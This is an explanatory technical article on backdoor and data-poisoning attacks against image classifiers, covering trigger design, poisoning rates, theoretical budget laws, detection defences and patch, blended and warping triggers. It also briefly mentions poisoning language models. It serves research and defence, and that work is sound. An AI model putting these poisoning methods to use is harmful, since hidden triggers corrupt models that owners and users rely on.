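# Feature-level backdoor attacks on image classifiers

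## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what are features and layers?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual backdoor makes it assign every picture with the trigger to a single class that the attacker chose, called the target class. The model labels pictures without the trigger much as it would without the backdoor, so an owner who tests it on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong. Feature-level attacks work through features, the numbers that the classifier computes from the pixels on the way to its answer.

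Research on backdoors in image classifiers began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Earlier researchers had poisoned the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors. *BadNets* examined what a dishonest supplier could do to a deep network when a customer outsources its training. In a handwritten-digit classifier, one bright pixel in the corner of the image changed the predicted digit. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of images with the pixel. A road-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign to which Gu and colleagues had stuck a yellow Post-it note. The survey *Backdoor Learning*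 (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all later poisoning attacks build on this method.

### From pixels to a class

Take a photograph of a dog. The classifier receives it as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights (filters) slide across the picture, and each filter gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those numbers instead of to the pixels. Gu and colleagues write one such step as

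$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_0$ is the image, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases that training sets, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The numbers $a_i$ are the activations of layer $i$, which is to say its features.

Early layers respond to simple patterns and later layers to more complex ones. In the network that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) examined, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. Small shifts or rotations of the image changed the first layer's features drastically and the top layer's much less. Networks learn these features rather than having them designed by hand. The review *Deep learning for computational biology* gives the example of detectors for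 noses and eyes, which networks can learn from labelled examples alone. Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some influence over the detectors.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that such interpretations of features usually rest on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures and can mislead. For example, one fifth-layer feature in the 2013 study turned out to respond to the grass in the background instead of the objects in front of it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) provides some firmer evidence. Its participants did not know which layer a feature came from, but could still match its patterns reasonably well across most layers. This shows that people can recognise the features, but doesn't prove that "dog face" is the right name for any of them.

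For a sense of scale, *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information* describes a well-known eight-layer network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. Each of its five convolutional layers produces between 43,264 and 253,440 numbers. Next come two layers of 4,096 numbers each, then an output layer with one score for each of 1,000 classes. The second 4,096-number layer is called the penultimate layer because it comes just before the output.

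Everything up to the penultimate layer makes up the feature extractor, $h$. It turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, and a linear read-out turns that vector into class probabilities:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h(x) + b)$$

Class $k$ has a row of weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and its score is $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. Softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one without changing their order, so the network predicts the class with the highest score. One can split the network the same way at any earlier layer, but the part after the split is then no longer linear.

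This form shows what a trigger has to accomplish. Let $x$ be the dog, $y$ the class "dog", $t$ the target class and $x'$ the same picture with the trigger. The target class overtakes "dog" exactly when

$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) > s_y(x) - s_t(x)$$

(and it has to beat the other classes in the same way). The right-hand side is the lead "dog" had before the trigger was added. The left-hand side is how far the trigger moves the image in feature space, where each image is a point, along the direction that separates the two classes. Poisoned training can meet this condition by changing $h$, so that the trigger causes a large movement, or by changing $W$, so that a movement that already occurred now counts towards the target. Many defences use the same space and rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate groups there (latent separability).

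### An attack in numbers

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 50,000 images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker has taken 250 images from nine of the classes, put a small trigger on each and relabelled them all as the tenth class, "truck", which is the target class. The poisoning rate is 250/50,000, or 0.5%. The training set now holds 5,250 images labelled "truck", and 4.8% of those are poisoned, nearly ten times the overall rate.

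The company tests the finished model on 10,000 new images, and the model classifies 9,400 correctly, a clean accuracy of 94%. The attacker adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that do not show trucks, and the model classifies 8,820 of them as trucks, an attack success rate of 98%.

Both measures can make an attack look better than it is. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over the whole test set, which includes images already in the target class. If the target class is trucks, a trigger that did nothing would still score about 10%, because a good classifier labels real trucks correctly. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide damage to a single class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as their sticker, average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy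 on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Li and colleagues put the attacker's aims into one objective:

$$\min_{t,w}\; R_s + \lambda_1 R_b + \lambda_2 R_p$$

Here $t$ is the trigger and $w$ is the model's weights. $R_s$ is the share of ordinary images that the model gets wrong, $R_b$ is the share of triggered images that miss the attacker's label, and $R_p$ is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program can spot. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the attacker cares about $R_b$ and $R_p$. BadNets is the case with a fixed trigger and $\lambda_2 = 0$, where the attacker makes no effort to disguise the poisoned images.

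### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed, often too slightly to see, so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Unlike a backdoor, it requires no tampering with the classifier's training. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". Li and colleagues note that computing the change generally takes many queries to the model, whereas a backdoor attacker already has the trigger and only needs to apply it.

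Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, acknowledge that an attacker gains little by corrupting a model to plant the simplest backdoors. A universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model on nearly any image, has the same effect as a pixel-pattern backdoor and doesn't require changing the model. Corrupting the model has other advantages, though. The trigger can be far smaller. They planted a one-pixel backdoor in an ImageNet classifier that worked on 99% of triggered images, while clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. The trigger can also be something already in the scene, such as a rare car colour, so nobody has to modify the image. In their account, someone making an adversarial example searches for features that the model already treats as evidence for a class, whereas a backdoor attacker adds a new one during training.

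### What the attacker can reach

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations by what each side controls. "Inference" here means running the finished model on new images.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can change | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Images and labels | Data, training, model and inference |
| Control of training | Data and training procedure, but not the architecture | The finished model and inference |
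| Supply of a pretrained model | Data, training and model | Inference, and the model too if its weights are available |

Each row down the table gives the attacker more power and the defender less. Someone who controls training can also use an attack that needs only poisoned data, but someone who can only poison data cannot use an attack that requires control of training. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which row the attack belongs to. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) divides attacks more finely, by six points of entry, including collaborative learning, in which many parties train one model together, and tampering after deployment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov study an attacker who alters only the training code and never sees the data or the resulting model.

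In Gu and colleagues' version of the second situation, the customer accepts the model only if it reaches a required accuracy on images that the supplier has not seen. A backdoored model is designed to pass this test. They also tested the third situation, in which a user downloads a backdoored classifier of U.S. road signs and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model retrained from a clean U.S. classifier. The backdoor survived the retraining but was much weaker.

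*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could reach their training data, while 48.1% fine-tune third-party models, meaning they train them further on their own data. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, some 42% still drew part of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it beforehand. The paper also found that 20 of 32 published backdoor attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents drew a share in that range from public sources. The survey recruited respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and they worked with all kinds of data, so the percentages are only a rough guide for image classifiers. They suggest that the third row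 of the table deserves at least as much attention as the first, and that attacks at very low poisoning rates matter more than attacks at 20%.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The 250 poisoned images in the example above carry wrong labels. This is dirty-label poisoning, which Li and colleagues call poison-label. It works because images of a dog, a ship and a frog all labelled "truck" have nothing in common except the trigger, so the trigger is the easiest thing for the network to connect with the label. However, anyone who looks through the images labelled "truck" can see that some of the labels are wrong.

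In a clean-label attack, every altered image keeps its correct label. The attacker would alter 250 of the 5,000 real trucks, leave them labelled "truck", and put the trigger on a dog only at test time. Because a truck already has wheels and a cab, the network can learn the label without relying much on the trigger. Attackers therefore manipulate the features. The first clean-label attack that Li and colleagues describe distorted the target-class images so that their natural features became less useful and the network relied on the trigger instead. Another kind starts from an image with a visible trigger and subtly changes a target-class image until the two lie close together in feature space. The training image then looks normal to a person but has features similar to those of a triggered image. Correct labels help the altered images pass inspection, but Li and colleagues report that clean-label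 attacks generally succeed less often than dirty-label ones.

### Two meanings of "feature level"

Papers on backdoors use "feature level" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is the kind of image property that carries the trigger, which can range from a few pixels or a texture to an object or the style of the whole image. The second is how deep in the network's stack of layers the trigger takes effect. "Level of image features" is a good name for the first and "layer" for the second. Abbasi and colleagues similarly classify attacks separately by trigger type and by what they call representation stage, but representation stage also covers whether the trigger varies from image to image, so it doesn't measure depth.

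A network may detect a small patch of pixels in its first layer or in a much later one. Gu and colleagues used such patches as triggers in both a digit classifier and a road-sign detector. In the digit classifier, certain first-layer filters appeared to serve only to detect the patch. They found no such filters in the road-sign detector, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active when the sticker was present and only then. Gu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the network has to build its detector over several layers because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles. To test whether the late neurons mattered, they amplified them in the U.S. model before retraining it on Swedish signs. This cut the new model's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to as low as 30.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary signs from 74.9% to 59.4%.

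## Why do image classifiers learn backdoors so easily?

The neurons in late layers that responded only to Gu and colleagues' stickers came from ordinary training, which adjusts a network's features until they predict the labels. In the poisoned road-sign data, the sticker always predicted its label. Researchers often call classifiers fragile for this reason, but the word covers several weaknesses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A classifier may have the capacity to learn an extra rule without changing its normal behaviour. It may learn such a rule from very few poisoned images. Or slightly changing an image may flip the classifier's answer even when its training data wasn't poisoned.

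### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is the same kind of thing as the features a classifier ought to learn. By "feature" they mean a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it shows cat ears, not the numbers that a layer computes. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and left every label unchanged. Models trained on these photographs were biased towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is hard to say what a detector should flag. In another test, which left the training data unchanged, adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

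They conclude that no defence can find poisoned images without assuming something about the data or the attack. A defender who knew how often cats wear hats in clean data could notice the extra ones, but nobody has such a detailed description of natural images. Existing defences assume, for instance, that the trigger is small, that poisoned images form a separate group in feature space, or that training on them doesn't improve accuracy on clean images. The hat violates the first assumption, and a well-designed clean-label attack can violate the last. The argument rests on examples rather than a proof, but the examples show that "find the feature that doesn't belong" is not a well-defined task.

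Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output, on an image with property $\phi$, of models whose training data included exactly $k$ other images with that property. "Output" here is the margin by which the model favours the label that the image carries in the dataset. The strength of the property is the gain from one more example:

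$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a great deal with that breed, while one more photograph containing sky changes almost nothing. The assumption is that, at a chosen number of examples, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other property shared by equally many images. The justification comes from the attack's own success. With no poisoned images the model ignores the trigger, and with all of them it obeys, so the output has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural property were stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to pick out the weaker one. (A defender might well see one, since the attacker knows about the planted trigger and may not know about the natural one.)

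The assumption leads to a detector that searches for the group of training images with the greatest mutual influence, because poisoned images support one another strongly. To measure this influence, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the poisoned data for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then estimated how much the presence of each training image raises the model's output on every other image. An exact search is too slow, so they used an approximate one, deleted the 10% of images it ranked most suspicious (20% in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was between 10.7% and 75.6% before the deletion and between 83.1% and 85.1% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight cases,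 but in one clean-label attack it reached only 71.3%.

The assumption failed once, in a dirty-label attack with 5% of the images poisoned, where the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Models trained on a random half of the data, with about 1,250 poisoned images each, had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues used 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images each, the strength reappeared. The chance that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one on the strength estimate rose from 61% to 99%. The poisoning rate was about 5% in both cases, which suggests that the number of poisoned images matters as well as their share.

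### Room for a second classifier

A network that learns the trigger must also keep following the rules it uses for other images. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, work out when this is possible. They consider two classes and a learner that looks for a classifier with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned images.

The simplest case is a linear classifier whose data vary in only some of the available directions. For example, if one corner pixel is always black in a set of handwritten digits, the classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its predictions on ordinary digits. If an attacker brightens the pixel in enough images and relabels them, the learner can fit the whole training set only by giving the pixel a large weight, which creates the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data leave unused.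 If the data occupy $s$ of $d$ directions and every point lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, a random direction works as a trigger with probability $1-\delta$ once $d$ is on the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, because nearly all of it lies outside the directions the data use.

Manoj and Blum generalise this with memorization capacity, which concerns groups of inputs that never occur in ordinary data. It is the largest number of separate groups that classifiers in the family can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the two main results, which are that a successful attack exists if the capacity is above zero for the images that the attacker's triggers can produce, and that no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's definition of success if it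 is zero.

In this theory, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the desired success rate, but not on the size of the clean dataset. With enough clean data, the poisoning rate can therefore be arbitrarily small. This is because the learner must classify every training image correctly, so it cannot ignore a few odd images as noise. Manoj and Blum also show how a different learner can avoid this problem. If the defender limits the size of a linear classifier's weights, and the trigger is smaller than the margin between the classes, then no permitted classifier fits a sufficiently poisoned training set. The defender can then detect the attack because the training loss stays above zero.

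Fragility here means spare capacity, and the proofs are solid for the classifiers they cover. But Manoj and Blum's worked examples are mainly linear, and they don't measure the memorization capacity of a deep image network. Their theorems also don't establish how strong a trigger must be when little of the training data is poisoned.

### How strong must the trigger be?

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) answer that question exactly for a very small model. They claim that the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to backdoor.

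There are two classes, source and target. Clean source points scatter around a centre $+\mu$ and clean target points around $-\mu$, with the same Gaussian noise, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the source points, shifts each of them by $\alpha v$, and labels them as target. Here $v$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. Because $\pi$ is a share of one of two equal classes, the poisoning rate for the whole dataset is $\pi/2$. The classifier is a single neuron:

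$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Least squares fits $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to labels of $+1$ for source and $-1$ for target, so the sign of the output gives the predicted class. Without the squared term, the neuron is a linear read-out, which Seddik and Seddik use to represent any model whose features stay frozen during training. With the squared term, the neuron has one feature of its own, $t = u\cdot x$. In the feature-learning case, they set $u$ to the trigger's direction, adjusted for the noise.

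The class separation $S$ is half the distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise, so $S = 1.5$ gives a clean accuracy of 93%. The factor $T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ converts the trigger's strength $\alpha$ into the same units, giving a trigger size of $A = \alpha T$. The main results assume a hidden trigger, which is at right angles to the difference between the classes in these units and so has no effect on a clean model's output.

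When the features are frozen, the poisoned points tilt $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score falls in proportion to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger to get the same effect.

The squared term changes this. In clean data $t^2$ has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help to predict the label and least squares sets $\beta$ to zero. In poisoned data the shifted points have $t^2$ near $A^2$, compared with about 1 for clean points, and all of them carry the target label. A large $t^2$ now predicts "target", and the fit gives it a weight of

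$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2$$

The poison gives the model a trigger detector that the clean model did not have. This detector lowers the score of a triggered test point with $t \approx A$ by about $|\beta| A^2/2$, which is proportional to $\pi A^4$. One factor of $A^2$ comes from the weight that the poison produced, and the other from the size of the test point's feature. While the poison is very scarce, this shift is $A^2/2$ times as large as the one from the linear tilt, so it is twice as large for a trigger of two standard deviations and eight times as large for a trigger of four.

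As $\pi$ shrinks and the trigger grows to compensate, the attack success rate tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{q}{q+4}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression on the left is for frozen features, with $e = \pi\alpha^2T^2$, and the one on the right is for a learned feature, with $q = \pi\alpha^4T^4$. Solving each for the strength that gives a success rate $a$ yields the budget laws:

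$$\alpha_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{S\,(S+\Phi^{-1}(a))}{1+2S^2}$$

The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ with frozen features but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with a learned feature. For $S = 1.5$, $T = 1$ and 90% success, $\kappa = 1.5 \times 2.78 / 5.5 = 0.759$, using $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$.

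| Share of source class poisoned ($\pi$) | Strength needed, frozen features | Strength needed, learned feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 5.95 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

These are limiting values, and they are still fairly inaccurate at $\pi = 0.01$. There, Seddik and Seddik's exact expressions give a success rate of about 80% for a learned-feature trigger of strength 5.95. Reaching 90% requires a strength of about 7.7, which reduces the ratio to 3.3. The approximation is good at $\pi = 0.0001$, where a strength of 18.8 gives a success rate of 89%.

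The learned feature makes the attack easier but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. For $S = 1.5$, the success rate levels off at about 98.5% in both kinds of model, however strong the trigger. In both, the poison changes clean accuracy only by a term in $\pi^2$, because the small losses in one class cancel the small gains in the other.

A strength of 18.8 looks enormous when the class centres are only three standard deviations apart. It need not be conspicuous in a picture, however. By the definition of $T$, a direction in which images of one class hardly vary has a large $T$, so a faint pattern along it already amounts to many standard deviations. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary has this the wrong way round and describes high-variance directions as the cheap ones.)

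### How far the experiments reach

Seddik and Seddik report the gap between learned and frozen features on two classes from each of three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the attack succeeds on 97% of triggered points with a learned feature and 15% with frozen ones. For ships and birds, it succeeds on 53% and 33%. On synthetic data, the same weak trigger succeeds 8% of the time in both cases, and the gap appears only with stronger triggers (70% against 33% at $\alpha = 5$).

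Seddik and Seddik report that they trained and tested these models on points drawn from Gaussians, not on images. They estimated the class means and the covariance from each image collection, then used these to draw 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points. The experiments therefore check the algebra under realistic means and covariances, but not whether real images follow Gaussian distributions. Some results also don't match the theory. In theory both models have the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST the paper reports 97% with the learned feature and 85% without it. The theory also limits the attack's success rate to about 99% for a model with 97% clean accuracy, but the table has several entries of 100%. Without an explanation for these mismatches, the gap between 97% and 15% is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Seddik and Seddik also plot a similar gap for a neural network,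 but they don't describe the network.

In the main theory, $u$ already points at the trigger, so this direction doesn't have to be learned. In a separate calculation at $\pi = 0.1$, $u$ was trained along with everything else. Its overlap with the trigger reached 95% of the maximum for a trigger of four standard deviations and 64% for one of sixteen, and the success rate came within 3 percentage points of the best any direction could give. Partial overlap is often enough because the less demanding law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% at $\pi = 0.01$ and 10% at $\pi = 0.0001$.

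Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Seddik and Seddik present the theory as a mechanism for this result, but it fits only loosely, because the law requires a fixed share of poison, not a fixed number, for a trigger of fixed strength. If the clean data grow a hundredfold and the number of poisoned points stays the same, the trigger must become 3.2 times stronger with a learned feature and ten times stronger with frozen features. Manoj and Blum's theory does give a constant number, because their learner must fit every poisoned example, whereas least squares accepts errors on a few examples to reduce the average error. Large networks that fit nearly all of their training images may be closer to Manoj and Blum's learner.

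Seddik and Seddik add to the case for fragility by showing how training on a small amount of poisoned data can produce a feature that detects the trigger. They prove this for one neuron and two Gaussian classes. The exponent of $-1/4$ comes from squaring a single feature, so there is no particular reason to expect the same exponent in a deep network. However, features in a deep network can probably also adapt to the trigger and amplify it.

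### Fragility without any poison

Adversarial examples also fool clean classifiers. *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way networks discard information. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), whose example is a digit classifier that reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs. If the answer depends on only a few combinations of pixels, an attacker needs to change only those.

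Gao and colleagues prove, for a constructed dataset, that a linear network that reproduces every label exactly is less robust than it could be. They take every string of $d$ plus and minus signs, multiply each by a random matrix to get a point in $d$ dimensions, and label the point by the string's last sign. Points from different classes are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart, so the best possible classifier can withstand changes that grow with $\sqrt d$. But the linear network has to recover the last sign along one particular direction, and the classes are only a fixed distance apart in that direction, whatever $d$ is. A change of fixed size therefore flips its answer, which gives it about $1/\sqrt d$ of the attainable robustness. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, and real photographs are not random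 mixtures of signs.

They trained ten linear networks with $d = 12$ and compared the predicted compression with the measured one. The two agreed to within 0.05 in nine networks. In the tenth, the predicted value was 0.07 and the measured value was 0.78, and a condition that the prediction relies on did not hold. A further theorem extends the argument to nonlinear networks, but only for small steps around a given point. The full-length version has a bolder title, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026), but the results in the short version better support the weaker claim that feature compression "may be" the root cause.

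This exploits evidence that the clean model already accepts, so it differs from the fragility that a backdoor attacker creates. Seddik and Seddik's model contains both cases. A trigger at right angles to the class difference fools the clean model 6.7% of the time at $S = 1.5$, which is the model's ordinary error rate. A strong enough trigger that points partly towards the target class can fool it 100% of the time without any poisoning, and Seddik and Seddik decline to call that a backdoor.

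Adversarial fragility and backdoors also have different causes. Lu told the University of Iowa (2026) that adversarial fragility follows from the compression itself, not only from non-robust features in the training data. A planted backdoor depends entirely on what the attacker put in the data. The two accounts do fit together in one respect, since a classifier that bases its answer on a few directions is easy to attack along those directions and leaves the others free for the kind of extra rule that Manoj and Blum describe. None of these papers tests whether networks that compress more are also easier to backdoor.

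### Poison near the decision boundary

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, look for the weakness in the shape of the trained classifier's feature space. Most images of a class lie in a dense cluster around the class average, and few lie between clusters. For two classes with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in feature space, they define an ambiguous band of points $z$ near the midpoint:

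$$\left|\left(z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Inside a cluster, thousands of correctly labelled images keep the boundary in place. The band contains hardly any, so there is little to counteract a relabelled image there. Feng and colleagues estimate that such an image shifts the network's weights about ten times as much as a relabelled image from the interior of a cluster. Their main proposition is that, as the number of poisoned images $k$ grows, the share of the band not classified as the target class shrinks like $e^{-k}$, while ordinary images mostly keep their classes because they lie outside the band.

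Their attack uses a faint pattern that makes images of every class land close together in feature space, ideally in the sparse region between classes. When they poisoned five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (0.01%), a standard 18-layer network classified 99.4% of triggered images as the target class in the dirty-label version and 99.8% in the clean-label version. In these tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had data from the same source. The success rate was at least 88% for the other networks and levels of attacker knowledge they tried. By comparison, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned hundreds of images in their experiments, using triggers that were not tailored to the network's features.

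Of the works discussed here, Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that full-sized image networks can learn a backdoor from very little poison. Their explanation is less secure than this result. They state that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5%, but in their own results for TinyImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, convolutional networks lose between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points. About ten poisoned images should not cause that loss if their influence stays within a nearly empty band. The theory also assumes without proof that the triggered images settle midway between the classes. They might instead be easy to relabel because the pattern packs them so tightly together that labelling five of them is enough to label them all. Testing this would mean moving the cluster while keeping its size fixed, but the published ablations vary only the strength of the pattern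 and the number of images the attacker used to design it.

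## How do triggers made from pixels, styles and objects differ?

Seddik and Seddik treated a trigger as a direction in space. A real attacker has to change a picture, and can use a block of pixels, the colours, the lighting or an object in the scene as the trigger. Subtle changes are harder for people to notice, but they are often harder for the network to learn, in which case the attacker needs more poisoned images or more control over training.

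### Patches and blended patterns

BadNets works at the lowest level of image features, with a fixed pattern that replaces a small block of pixels. If $p$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. When the patch keeps its size and place, the same numbers appear in every poisoned image, so a single filter that matches them is enough to detect it. The attacker needs access to some training images and their labels, but not to the model.

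The patch is visible in the images, and it also affects the model's behaviour in a way that can be detected. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to four backdoored networks. In three of them, the highlighted area moved to the patch when it was present, but in clean versions of the same networks it did not. The fourth, AlexNet, had learned the backdoor poorly and showed no such shift.

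A blended trigger, known as Blend, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image instead:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows through. No single pixel gives a clear signal, so the network must combine weak evidence from many pixels. The attacker has the same access as with a patch. Blend is invisible only when $\alpha$ is small, although *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) calls it the first invisible backdoor attack. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, found both Blend and BadNets images easy to tell from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the Blend trigger changed pixel values by about 19 on a scale of 0 to 255 (root mean square), compared with 14 for the patch.

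### Which properties of a patch matter?

Papers on patch triggers use different sizes, colours and poisoning rates, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Abad and colleagues therefore varied these properties together. Their patches measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, in black, white or green, at the centre or in one of the four corners. The poisoning rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. They used three image collections and four networks, and repeated each combination five times. (They give the total as 11,120 backdoored models. The design they describe comes to 9,920, and the difference equals the number of runs with green patches on MNIST, whose images are grey and which they say they left out.)

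All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet. In three of them, Abad and colleagues trained only the final layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale features. These networks cannot learn a new patch detector in their convolutional layers, so the patch has to produce distinctive features in the existing filters.

Patch size had the largest effect. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a black patch in the bottom-right corner, widening the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. For AlexNet on MNIST, the smaller patches succeeded about 10% of the time and the largest up to 80%. Once the patch was large, the poisoning rate made little difference. Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than poisoning rate, and the comparison is reasonably fair, since they varied both the patch's area and the poisoning rate fourfold.

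No patch position or colour worked best in every case. Small patches worked better in the corners of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but on TinyImageNet most patches worked only in the centre. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred. A black patch in the corner of a handwritten digit image mostly failed because the corner is already black.

Abad and colleagues found that AlexNet resisted the attack almost completely when training could change only its last layer. The success rate rose when training could also change its other fully connected layers. They infer that backdoors are easier to plant in networks trained from scratch. Seddik and Seddik's theory predicts the same, but Abad and colleagues' evidence comes from partly unfreezing one architecture, and none of the models in the main comparison were trained from scratch. Abad and colleagues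 also suggest that larger networks are more vulnerable because they have more capacity. They acknowledge that capacity alone doesn't explain AlexNet's resistance, and suspect the placement of its dropout layers, which switch off random features during training.

### Faint changes across the whole image

WaNet bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker takes a small grid of random displacements and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, which gives a displacement $w(u)$ for every position $u$. The triggered image takes each pixel from a slightly different place in the original:

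$$x'(u) = x(u + w(u))$$

Warping changes the pixel values differently in each picture, so no fixed pattern reveals the trigger. The network has to detect the warp from how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. In the attack Abad and colleagues describe, the attacker runs the training, warps 10% of the images and relabels them as the target class. The attacker also applies a warp with added noise to another 20% but keeps their correct labels. These images stop the network from treating any distortion as the trigger, because only the attacker's particular warp predicts the target class.

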